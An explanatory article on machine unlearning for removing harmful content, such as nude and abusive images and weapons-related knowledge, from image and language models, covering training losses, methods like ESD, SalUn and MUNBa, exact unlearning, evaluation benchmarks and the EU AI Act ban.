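# Removing harmful content from generative models by machine unlearning, and using signals from the training data to guide it

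## Why generative models produce harmful content, and what it means to make them forget

Generative models are machine learning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of existing material. Much of that material comes from the open web, and some of it is harmful, including sexual images of people who never agreed to them, depictions of child abuse, and instructions for making weapons. Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. Ideally, the result is the same as a model trained without that data from the start, but without the expense of retraining.

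Machine unlearning is older than generative AI. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace it to work from 2001 on removing training examples from support vector machines, an early kind of classifier. Interest grew with the European Union's data protection law, whose "right to be forgotten" lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers wanted to know whether a company could remove the influence of one person's data from a model already trained on data from thousands of people. Interest in unlearning for copyright and safety came later. By early December 2024, Bogen and colleagues had counted 810 preprints that matched their search for unlearning, 428 of them from that year.

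### How training puts material into a model

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, developers show it real text and score each prediction with a loss, a number saying how badly the model predicts an example. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the usual loss is

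loss = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

The true next token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. A low loss therefore means the model has learned the example well.

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and has the model predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the model's prediction. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts the noise it predicts step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

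Both kinds of model learn in the same way. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, which often run to billions. The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises a loss fastest, so training moves them a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats the process with the next examples. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, usually to give a finished model a new skill or manner.

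Nobody can delete a training example from a model the way they would delete a row from a database. Training on one picture changes a huge number of parameters very slightly, and training on the next picture changes the same parameters again, so no part of the finished model belongs to either picture alone.

### Where harmful output comes from

The simplest reason generative models produce harmful content is that their training data contains it. A model trained on scraped pornography, or on posts explaining how to break into computers, gets better at predicting such material, and being able to predict it is enough to produce it.

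Memorisation is a narrower cause of harmful output. Useful models mostly generalise, but they also store some of their training data almost exactly and sometimes reproduce it. The harm comes from particular examples, such as a phone number or a photograph of an identifiable victim, which do damage if the model reproduces them even once, however rare such content was in the training data.

A model can also combine harmless pieces into a harmful whole. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a high-school chemistry curriculum, from which one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules even though no lesson contains them. They make the same point about privacy. Even after a developer removes every record about one person, the model may still infer that person's state of health from what it learned about similar people if a user types in the person's address and demographic details.

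This distinction determines whether there are specific harmful examples to forget. If the harmful content is memorised text or an abusive image, someone can in principle identify the training example responsible. Harmful answers about chemistry draw on examples that are each harmless, and removing them all would also remove the model's general knowledge of chemistry.

The image dataset LAION-5B is the best-known real case of harmful material in training data. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022 as an index of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index included links to child sexual abuse material. He flagged more than 3,000 suspected entries, and child-protection organisations confirmed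 roughly a thousand. LAION withdrew the dataset, checked it against lists from such organisations and removed 2,236 links. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

That is about one link in 2.6 million, which suggests how hard such material is to find. The cleaned release also did not change the models that people had already trained on the old one and copied to their own machines. Retraining on clean data would remove only some of the ways a model can learn to produce abusive images. A model that learns what children look like from family photographs, and what sexual acts look like from adult pornography, has learned both parts of an abusive image without having seen one.

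### What the European ban requires

European law now makes developers responsible for part of this problem. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

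A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, breaks the rule if the system exists to make such material. A provider also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light. A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system in their own work or business, breaks the rule only by using the system to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

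The regulation leaves fairly open what counts as a safeguard. Its preamble suggests data cleaning, refusal training, controls on prompts and outputs, content filters and abuse detection, among others. It does not name unlearning, though nothing in the list excludes it. To be adequate, a measure has to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The preamble adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate such material. The law therefore covers what a marketed system will do for a user, and a provider could comply with a model that still holds the capability in its parameters. Openly released models are harder to deal with because anyone can fine-tune them, and much will depend on how much fine-tuning counts as "significant" modification. The Commission has published draft guidelines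 on the bans, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

### The general objective

An unlearning method starts by dividing the training data. The forget set holds the examples whose influence is to go. The retain set holds the rest, whose influence should stay; in practice developers usually work with a sample of it, because the whole is too large to go through again. Most methods then fine-tune the existing model to make one combined quantity small:

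L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. L_retain is usually the standard training loss on the retain set, so keeping it low keeps the model competent. L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set. α sets how much retained ability counts relative to forgetting.

The crudest choice for L_forget is the ordinary loss with a minus sign, known as gradient ascent, since each step now climbs the gradient on the forget set where training descended it. With g_f for the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, g_r for the gradient on the retain set, and η for the size of the step, one update is

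θ ← θ + η · g_f − η · α · g_r.

Nothing in the climbing term tells training when to stop. A model can always predict the forget set worse than it does now, and past a certain point it does so by ceasing to write sensible text at all. The retaining term is meant to limit this, and how well it works depends on how far the two gradients, g_f and g_r, agree. To a first approximation, the climbing term alone changes the retain loss by η times their dot product, so when the gradients point the same way, forgetting raises the retain loss. This is collateral forgetting, the loss of knowledge or quality that was meant to be kept.

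The formula doesn't specify how to choose the forget set, and its simple version counts every example in the set equally, although some may be deeply memorised and others barely learned. A fuller version gives each forget example its own example weight, a number that sets how much it counts. Choosing these weights and α well requires information about the data, such as measurements of loss, memorisation and gradients.

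### Exact unlearning and what it costs

All of this is approximate unlearning, an update that takes little compute and is meant to approximate the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Exact unlearning produces that model, most obviously by deleting the forget set and retraining from scratch. Researchers often call this retraining the gold standard and compare approximate methods with it when they have the resources.

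Developers can seldom retrain a full-scale model from scratch, because doing so discards all the work that went into the first model and must be repeated for each new batch of removal requests. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could collect requests and handle many in one run, but thousands of requests would still require many runs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to redo only part of the training.

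Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published the best-known scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), in 2021. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines their answers, for example by a vote. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves a copy of the model after each slice. When someone asks for an example to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it, starting from the last copy saved before that example's slice. With 20 shards of equal size, one request takes at most a twentieth of the computation of full training.

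Sharding avoids less retraining when deletion requests are spread across many shards. Twenty requests landing at random on 20 shards will touch about 13 of them on average. Each model also sees only part of the data, which tends to make it weaker. Classifiers can combine their answers by voting, but there is no obvious equivalent for image generators that each produce a different picture. The scheme also has to be in place before training starts. Bogen and colleagues note that such methods can't be applied afterwards to an existing model like Llama 3 405B, a large language model that Meta trained in the normal way.

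*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that keeps a single model and logs its training run. For each small batch, the log records the examples, the random seed, the learning rate (the step size) and the update to which the batch contributed. The fixed part of the log takes 32 bytes per batch, and the list of examples is stored separately. When a deletion request comes in, the system finds the earliest update that used any forgotten example, loads the last usable checkpoint from before it, and reruns training from there. Dummy text with a weight of zero takes each forgotten example's place in the schedule, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The system replays the retained examples in their original order with the original seeds. The operator can erase the forgotten text from the training data store before the replay starts.

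For this to be exact, the training code has to sum the losses in a batch rather than average them, because removing an example from an average changes the divisor, which rescales the gradients of the remaining examples. Replay also has to skip any update whose examples have all been deleted, because the optimiser (the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes) changes its own state even when the gradient is zero.

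On Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the examples and compared the replayed model with a separate run of the same altered schedule. All 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model state matched bit for bit, as did the optimiser's state. The match also held for Llama 3.2 1B in a test that removed 400 of the 4,000 examples in TOFU, a benchmark built around fictitious authors. Both tests continued training from published models, on single graphics processors with fixed software. The log therefore covers only the data used in the continued training, not the web text from the models' original training.

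On a smaller model, Pythia 160M, Abdullah X also tried closing the gaps left by deleted examples, packing the retained examples together as an ordinary retraining run would. In all four deletion tests, the final parameters differed from those obtained with the gaps left in place. Many different models can therefore count as "trained without the forget set", one for each way of ordering and batching the retained examples. Anyone who claims exact unlearning has to specify which of these models they mean, or make the claim about the distribution of possible models.

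The weak point is the amount of computation, since scattered requests can force nearly full replay, as Abdullah X acknowledges. As a rough calculation, if k forgotten examples each appear once, at random places in the run, the earliest falls on average 1/(k+1) of the way through, and replay can skip only what came before it. The operator can skip half the run with one example, but only about 0.25% with four hundred. If the developers of an image model had logged a run on LAION-5B with the 2,236 links scattered through it, they could have skipped less than 0.05%. Sharding would do no better, since that many random examples would almost certainly hit all of a hundred shards. Both schemes suit occasional individual deletion requests, or a batch of bad data that appears late in training. For harmful material spread across a web-scale dataset, they amount to retraining, which is why nearly all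 practical work on such material is approximate.

### Removing data, and stopping an output

Even perfect retraining can fail to achieve what it was meant to. Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" now covers two different aims: removing the influence of training data from a model's parameters, and suppressing content in its outputs. They argue that methods for one often fail at the other, and that confusing the two has led policymakers to expect too much of unlearning.

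Unlearning is difficult partly because some of what people want to remove isn't stated in any training example. Observed information appears directly in the training data, like a sentence giving Susan's phone number. Latent information has to be inferred. For example, if one document mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can work out where Carlos will be, though no document contains that information. Bogen and colleagues use the term "higher-order concepts" for a third category, which includes knowledge, skills and capabilities that a model builds from many pieces of data. Deleting examples works directly on observed information because people can search a dataset for it. They can't search for a capability such as designing a toxin in the same way, so to remove it they must first decide which data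 to treat as its source.

Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so it can stand in for a model that a developer has retrained after deleting them all. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for one, because it learned the character from holiday photos that people took at Disney World and shared under open licences. Removal therefore succeeded without suppressing Mickey Mouse in the model's outputs.

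The removal was arguably incomplete, since the snapshots plainly show the character, but completing it requires a different choice of forget set. CommonCanvas's training images were selected by licence, while the unwanted output is a matter of appearance. Selecting by appearance means deciding whether to remove pictures of people in costume, and then perhaps other cartoon mice, and each expansion of the forget set removes more images that nobody objected to. The same problem arises with nudity or virology. Retraining is an exact solution only once someone has chosen the forget set, and for a broad concept there may be no right place to stop.

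Suppression, by contrast, may leave the material in the parameters, and unusual prompting may bring it out. It would probably not satisfy a law that demands deletion of the data itself. Some failures can occur even when removal or suppression succeeds. A user can paste the missing information into the prompt, and the model may then reason about it as well as before. An output that is harmless in itself may also supply the one step that a person with bad intentions lacked.

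Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is unlikely ever to deliver full legal compliance, and that regulators should settle for reasonable best efforts. Their argument is convincing against promises of a guarantee. It is less convincing against the more modest hope of making harmful output rarer and harder to get, since they accept that these methods can sometimes do that. The European ban's wording about reasonable and adequate safeguards is closer to this modest standard. For abuse images, Bogen and colleagues also accept that removal may be necessary in its own right, though not sufficient.

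Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and an output filter blocks some of what the model produces, but both leave the underlying material in the parameters. Unlearning tries to change the parameters so that the model no longer has that material, regardless of who asks for it or how. Many methods called unlearning fall short of this. Bogen and colleagues interpret most unlearning in generative AI as suppression, which is more like the training that makes models polite than like deletion.

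Unlearning matters most for models that developers release openly. A company that runs its own model can put filters around it and fix them when someone gets past them. Once people have downloaded a model, they can run it without any filter, so the only protection sure to come with it is whatever training has built into its parameters.

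## How harmful images are removed from diffusion models

Most research on removing harmful images uses Stable Diffusion, whose parameters anyone can download. Its first release included a filter for sexual images that users could easily disable. Unlearning methods instead change the network that makes the images, usually by altering one part of an ordinary training step.

### One training step

Stable Diffusion has an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers and can expand it again, a text encoder, which turns the caption into numbers, and a large network called a U-Net, which predicts noise. In a training step, the autoencoder compresses a picture with the caption c, and the training program mixes random noise ε into the result at a random noise level t, which gives x_t. The U-Net receives x_t, t and c and makes its prediction, ε_θ(x_t, c). Averaged over pictures,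 noise levels and noise draws, the squared-error loss is

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖².

The model also trains with the caption left blank, which gives it an unprompted prediction, ε_θ(x_t). Image generation uses both predictions:

ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t) + w · [ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t)].

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the model's prediction. The guidance scale w, often 7.5, multiplies this difference so that the picture follows the prompt closely.

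In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used gradient ascent to try to make a small diffusion model forget airplanes. The model had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Gradient ascent also ruined the model's images of the other nine classes. Fine-tuning only on those nine classes left the model still generating airplanes. A model retrained without airplanes generated something unrelated when asked for one and generated the other classes well.

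Most later methods keep the squared error but change the target the prediction has to match. Unlike gradient ascent, this gives the model a definite target.

### Random labelling

Random labelling began with image classifiers. The developer gives each forget picture a wrong label and fine-tunes the classifier on it. An image generator has no labels to swap, so Fan and colleagues swap prompts. With c for the harmful prompt and c′ for a harmless one, their objective is

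L(θ) = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, c′) − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² + α · L_retain(θ),

where L_retain is the ordinary diffusion loss on retained pictures. In the nudity experiments, c is "a photo of a nude person" and c′ is "a photo of a person wearing clothes". The program adds noise to a nude picture, runs the model on it once with each prompt, and penalises the difference between the two predictions. Once they agree, asking for a nude person gets the same result as asking for a clothed one.

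The first term alone would be just as small if the model learned to generate nude people when asked for clothed ones. The retain term prevents this by training the model on pictures of clothed people paired with the harmless prompt.

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a closely related method in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They train the model so that its images for an unwanted style, object or prompt match those for an "anchor" concept chosen in advance.

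### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) needs no pictures at all, only the name of the concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the distribution of images they would like the new model to have:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^μ.

P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that image x shows concept c. Dividing by it makes an image rarer the more clearly it shows the concept, and μ sets how strongly. Bayes' rule turns P_old(c | x) into a ratio of two quantities that the model can already estimate, the probability of the image with the prompt and without it. Diffusion models represent the slope of such log-probabilities as noise predictions, so the formula becomes a target for the prediction:

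target = ε_old(x_t) − μ · [ε_old(x_t, c) − ε_old(x_t)].

In each training step, the model being trained produces a partly denoised image for the prompt "nudity". A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program combines the two predictions into a target as guidance does, except that it subtracts the difference between them instead of adding it. It then adjusts the model being trained so that its prediction for "nudity" moves closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 such steps, one image at a time.

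Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the array without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". At μ = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. When generating with w = 7.5, the original model uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. If the unprompted prediction stays at 0.2, the erased model uses 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, so guidance moves the image away from nudity as strongly as it previously moved it towards nudity.

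The result also depends on which parameters are fine-tuned. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the U-Net. This suits removing an artist's style when the artist's name is in the prompt. ESD-u fine-tunes the other layers, which affect the image regardless of the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for removing nudity because a model can generate nude images from prompts that don't mention nudity, and because ESD-u performed best in their tests.

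*Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) found the opposite. In its test, built around the word "body", the original model produced nude images 74.18% of the time, ESD-u 43.30% and ESD-x 14.32% (both at μ = 3). Prompts that name the body may favour ESD-x, since they give the text pathway something to act on. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) speculates instead that pushing a model away from a concept is a poor training target when the concept is as common as nudity.

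### SalUn

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, chooses the parameters by measurement. Fan and colleagues compute the gradient of the diffusion loss on the forget set, once, at the original parameters θ₀. A parameter with a large gradient is one where a small change would strongly affect how the model predicts the forget pictures. They keep those above a threshold τ:

m_i = 1 if |∂L_forget/∂θ_i| ≥ τ at θ₀, and 0 otherwise.

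L_forget here is the ordinary loss on the forget set. With τ set to the median, half of the parameters pass the threshold. SalUn then runs random labelling but multiplies each update by m, so the other half keep their original values.

The threshold can be set too high or too low. On the airplane task, updating 90% of the parameters removed the airplanes but made the other images worse, while updating only 10% failed to remove them. A mask that picked parameters at random produced noisy images for "airplane" and made images of some other classes worse, so the gain doesn't come simply from changing fewer parameters.

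The best measurements come from image classifiers, where Fan and colleagues could retrain a model without the forgotten pictures for comparison. They scored each method by its average distance from the retrained model on four measures, which were accuracy on forgotten, retained and new pictures and the result of an attack that guesses whether a picture was in the training data. When they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, random labelling alone was 7.15 percentage points from the retrained model, and adding the mask cut this to 1.15.

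SalUn's mask is an early use of a training data signal, since the forget examples determine which parameters change. But the mask ignores the retain set, so it still selects parameters that matter for painting skin in nude pictures, even though they probably matter for portraits too. SalUn also weights all forget images equally, though later work weights them based on loss.

### Where the forget set for nudity comes from

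Fan and colleagues define the forget set as part of the training data, but for nudity they generated both the forget set and the retain set with Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of taking images from LAION-5B. The forget set contains 800 images generated from the prompt "a photo of a nude person", and the retain set contains 800 generated from "a photo of a person wearing clothes".

The experiment therefore shows only that the model stopped drawing a kind of picture it used to draw, which Bogen and colleagues would call suppression. It can't show that SalUn removed the influence of any training picture. Showing that would require finding the pictures from which the model learned about nudity and comparing the result with a model retrained without them. Fan and colleagues left out the retrained comparison even for a simpler test with ten object classes in Stable Diffusion, because it would have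 taken too many resources. Gandikota and colleagues say that ESD doesn't simulate the removal of known training items. They want to erase a concept that the model may have learned from a large and unknown part of its data.

Generated stand-ins let the developer work without the original data, but they sample only what the model usually generates for one plain prompt. If the model has memorised a photograph of a real victim, that photograph enters the forget set only if the model happens to reproduce it. Loss on these images measures how well the model predicts its own output, and reveals little about how well it learned a particular training example. A retain set of only clothed people also doesn't directly protect the model's ability to generate landscapes or animals.

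### How researchers measure success

Most papers test nudity removal with I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, even though many of the prompts contain no explicit wording. Researchers generate an image from each prompt and run NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD-u at μ = 1 reduced the number by 83%, to 134.

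Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, still produced 417 instances of nudity in the same test. Its training took about 150,000 hours of graphics processor time. At least by this measure, filtering the full training set reduced nudity less than 1,000 steps of fine-tuning did. The comparison isn't a clean test of deletion, since nobody knows how much nudity got past the filter.

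In Fan and colleagues' own comparison on I2P, SalUn produced fewer flagged images than ESD for every body part, and the difference was clearest for breasts.

NudeNet counts can be misleading. Gandikota and colleagues found that the detector gives too many false positives for male genitalia, and they checked those images by hand. Papers also use different parts of I2P. *Empty SPACE* (2026) uses only the 142 prompts related to nudity, so its results aren't comparable with counts over all 4,703. A method can also get a low nudity count by failing to draw a person, so *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports images with no recognisable person separately. These made up between 4.0% and 7.6% of ESD's images on four sets of prompts meant to get around safeguards.

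For image quality, the usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the averages (μ₁, μ₂) and covariances (Σ₁, Σ₂) of these features in two collections of pictures:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower score is better, and zero means that the two collections have the same averages and covariances. Researchers commonly generate images for 30,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and compare them with real photographs. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.50 and ESD-u scored 13.68. They suggest that ESD-u scored lower because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that avoids nudity resembles it more closely, rather than because unlearning improved the pictures. A stronger version of ESD-u, with μ = 3, scored 17.27. *Example-Based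 Spatial Guidance* compares images with the original model's output instead of photographs, so its score of 4.91 for ESD can't be compared with these scores.

FID on everyday scenes also fails to capture some of the collateral forgetting, which rose much faster than erasure as μ increased. At μ = 1, ESD-u erased 83% of nudity cases and reduced a classifier's accuracy on generated pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At μ = 3 the figures were 88% and 14%, and at μ = 10 they were 92% and 34%.

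Published scores for the same method can also differ widely. After Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase churches, a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the images. Fan and colleagues report 98.6% successful forgetting for ESD on the same class. Different settings may explain the gap. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) re-tested ten methods with new data and detectors. Most fell short, especially in preserving harmless content and resisting attempts to restore erased content.

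### Forgetting and retaining at the same time

Two papers presented at ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference, look for the cause of collateral damage in how methods combine their two losses. Wu and Harandi distinguish two problems in *MUNBa*. Conflict is the familiar one, in which a step that helps forgetting hurts retention. Dominance occurs when one gradient is much longer than the other, so their sum mostly follows the longer one. Both problems happened often when Wu and Harandi made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget randomly chosen pictures.

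Let d_f be the direction that improves forgetting fastest and d_r the direction that improves retention fastest. Suppose d_f has length 1, d_r has length 10, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. The dot product of their sum with d_f is 1 − 5 = −4, so a step equal to that sum undoes some of the forgetting.

Wu and Harandi treat forgetting and retention as two parties negotiating over the step u. In the theory of the mathematician John Nash, the parties settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains, or equivalently the sum of the logarithms:

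maximise log(d_f · u) + log(d_r · u), for steps u of limited length.

Solving their equations for two parties gives a simple answer, up to scale:

u = d_f/‖d_f‖ + d_r/‖d_r‖.

The method first scales each direction to length 1, then steps exactly halfway between them. In the example, both objectives now improve. They always do if the step is small enough, unless the two directions are exactly opposite.

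MUNBa stops at a point where no small step can improve forgetting without hurting the model's other abilities, or the reverse. The theory sets no minimum amount of forgetting, so the model may reach that point before it has forgotten much. MUNBa also treats the two goals equally and has no setting to favor one, though a developer removing abuse images may well accept worse landscape images in exchange for more certain removal. Wu and Harandi report a better trade-off than earlier methods on classifiers and on Stable Diffusion, and more resistance to adversarial prompts.

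Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, change the objective instead. Their method first takes a small trial step of size δ that improves retention, and then measures the forget loss at the point it reaches:

minimise L_retain(θ) + L_forget(θ − δ∇L_retain(θ)).

If the trial step would bring the forgotten material back, the second term is large. For small δ, the objective is approximately

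L_retain(θ) + L_forget(θ) − δ · ∇L_forget(θ) · ∇L_retain(θ).

The last term steers training towards parameters where the two gradients agree, so that forgetting does less damage. This method therefore tries to reduce the conflict between the gradients, whereas MUNBa finds the best compromise between them at each step.

The gains from Patel and Qiu's method vary with the dataset and the amount of data to forget. When classifiers had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the method averaged 0.89 points from a retrained model, against 2.15 for SalUn in their tests. When they had to forget half the data, SalUn was closer, at 2.18 against 2.62. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Patel and Qiu's method was much closer than SalUn at 10% (3.96 against 10.45) but only slightly closer at 50% (8.07 against 8.54). Patel and Qiu also applied their method to sexual images in Stable Diffusion but,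 as with the other methods, there is no comparison with a retrained model.

### When the other training data is out of reach

All the nudity experiments above rely on a prompt that picks out the unwanted pictures. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (Leonov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this class or concept unlearning and contrasts it with data unlearning, where the developer has particular pictures to remove and no prompt that singles them out. A photograph of one private person is a typical case. Data unlearning is closer to the original aim of machine unlearning, but it is harder because the developer can't use a prompt to generate more examples and may no longer have the rest of the training data.

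Panda, Varun and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, need only the forget set. Their starting point resembles ESD's: by Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of parameters given only the retained data is proportional to its probability given all the data, divided by the probability that those parameters assign to the forget data. After some simplifying assumptions, this becomes

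L(θ) = −(1 − γ) · E[k_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖²] + γ · Σ_i (θ_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²).

The first term is gradient ascent on the images to be forgotten, scaled by a factor k_t for each noise level. The second keeps each parameter near its original value μ_i. It does so more strongly where σ_i is small, meaning that the original training left little uncertainty about the parameter's value. γ sets the balance between the two terms.

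The method replaces the retain set with a penalty for moving parameters away from their old values. But closeness to those values is only a rough guide to whether the model keeps its old abilities, and the formula treats the parameters as independent of one another, which they are not. Panda and colleagues tested the method on three small image datasets and on artistic style in Stable Diffusion. They note that SalUn does poorly without retained data. SalUn's nudity experiments used generated data as a substitute, which works only when a prompt can produce it.

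Leonov and colleagues deal with one-step generators, fast models that turn noise into a finished picture in a single pass. Developers often make them by distillation, in which a slower diffusion model acts as the teacher. Suppose a share π of the teacher's training data was forget data:

p_teacher = π · p_forget + (1 − π) · p_retain.

Ordinary distillation trains the new generator until its pictures match p_teacher. Leonov and colleagues instead mix real forget pictures into the generator's output, so that they make up a share ρ of the mixture, and train until the mixture matches p_teacher. Since the mixture contains the forget pictures, the generator only has to supply the rest. They prove that if ρ equals π, the best possible generator produces exactly the retained distribution. The method needs no retained pictures, because the teacher already contains that information.

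This is one of the few results here about matching the distribution that retraining would learn, rather than suppressing unwanted outputs. So far the evidence comes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with whole classes as the forget set. Rare harmful pictures would be a much harder test. For the abuse material found in LAION-5B, π would be so small that the forget pictures would almost never appear in a training batch. A developer would have to set ρ far higher, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

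## How dangerous knowledge is removed from language models

Researchers can specify nudity as the concept to remove from an image model by putting the word in a prompt. Knowledge that would help someone make a weapon is harder to specify, because it consists of many facts that biologists and security engineers also use. Researchers therefore need texts that represent this knowledge and questions that measure how much of it remains. Most test their methods on three public benchmarks, only one of which concerns harmful content.

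### The three benchmarks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice benchmark covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The version in the conference paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), has 3,668 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li, Pan and colleagues had specialists write questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as its precursors and components, and withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored similarly on the withheld and public questions before and after unlearning, which suggests the public ones are a reasonable proxy. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that it could help, because building a weapon also takes reasoning through a long series of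 steps.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning for privacy in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The models must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because the authors don't exist, the models can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning a second copy without the forgotten authors also takes little compute. Researchers can therefore compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, at least for the fine-tuning stage, which the nudity experiments did not do.

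The comparison uses a truth ratio, which Maini and colleagues calculate for each question about a forgotten author:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer.

Maini and colleagues adjust each probability for the length of the answer. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model never trained on the invented authors to be forgotten. The p-value of this test is called forget quality, and researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as success because the difference between the two models is then not statistically significant. This is a weak standard for the smallest task, which has only 40 questions, since small samples make differences hard to detect. A second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of how well the model answers questions about the remaining invented authors,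 real authors and the wider world. With a harmonic mean, one measurement near zero pulls the whole score close to zero.

The third benchmark, *MUSE* (2024), uses news articles and books. GPT-4 wrote questions that a model should be able to answer only if it has learned a particular excerpt, with answers copied word for word from the text. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes MUSE as a test of forgetting copyrighted content, though MUSE also measures privacy leakage.

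Good results on TOFU or MUSE are only indirect evidence that a method can remove dangerous knowledge. The birthplace of one of TOFU's invented authors appears in a few training examples, and nothing else the model learned depends on it. Facts about viruses, by contrast, recur across thousands of papers, and much of ordinary biology depends on them.

### Why gradient ascent ruins the model

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget text, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. This loss grows without bound as p approaches zero, reaching about 23 at p = 0.0000000001, so another step can always raise it further.

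Gradient ascent's updates also fail to shrink as the model forgets. In a simple classifier, the gradient of log p with respect to the correct answer's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds because it raises p toward 1. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the factor grows from 0.01 when p = 0.99 to 0.99 when p = 0.01, and the push is strongest after the model has already forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, for a simple classification model and forget examples that overlap little, the model's distance from the original under gradient ascent grows in proportion to the number of steps.

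Gradient ascent on TOFU quickly drove model utility to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, even though the method does nothing but forget, because the target is a model that never saw the invented authors. Such a model gives fluent wrong answers, so one that writes nonsense is easy to tell apart from it. After two rounds of a related method, Maini and colleagues asked a model about an invented author's career, and its answer included "running running running".

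Stopping early could help if developers knew when to stop. On the 1% task, Zhang and colleagues got the best result at the sixth update, after which performance dropped sharply. They found no pattern that would let a developer predict the best stopping time. The sharp drop may also explain why the two papers disagree. Maini and colleagues found that none of their methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% task, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who measured after every update, found that some did.

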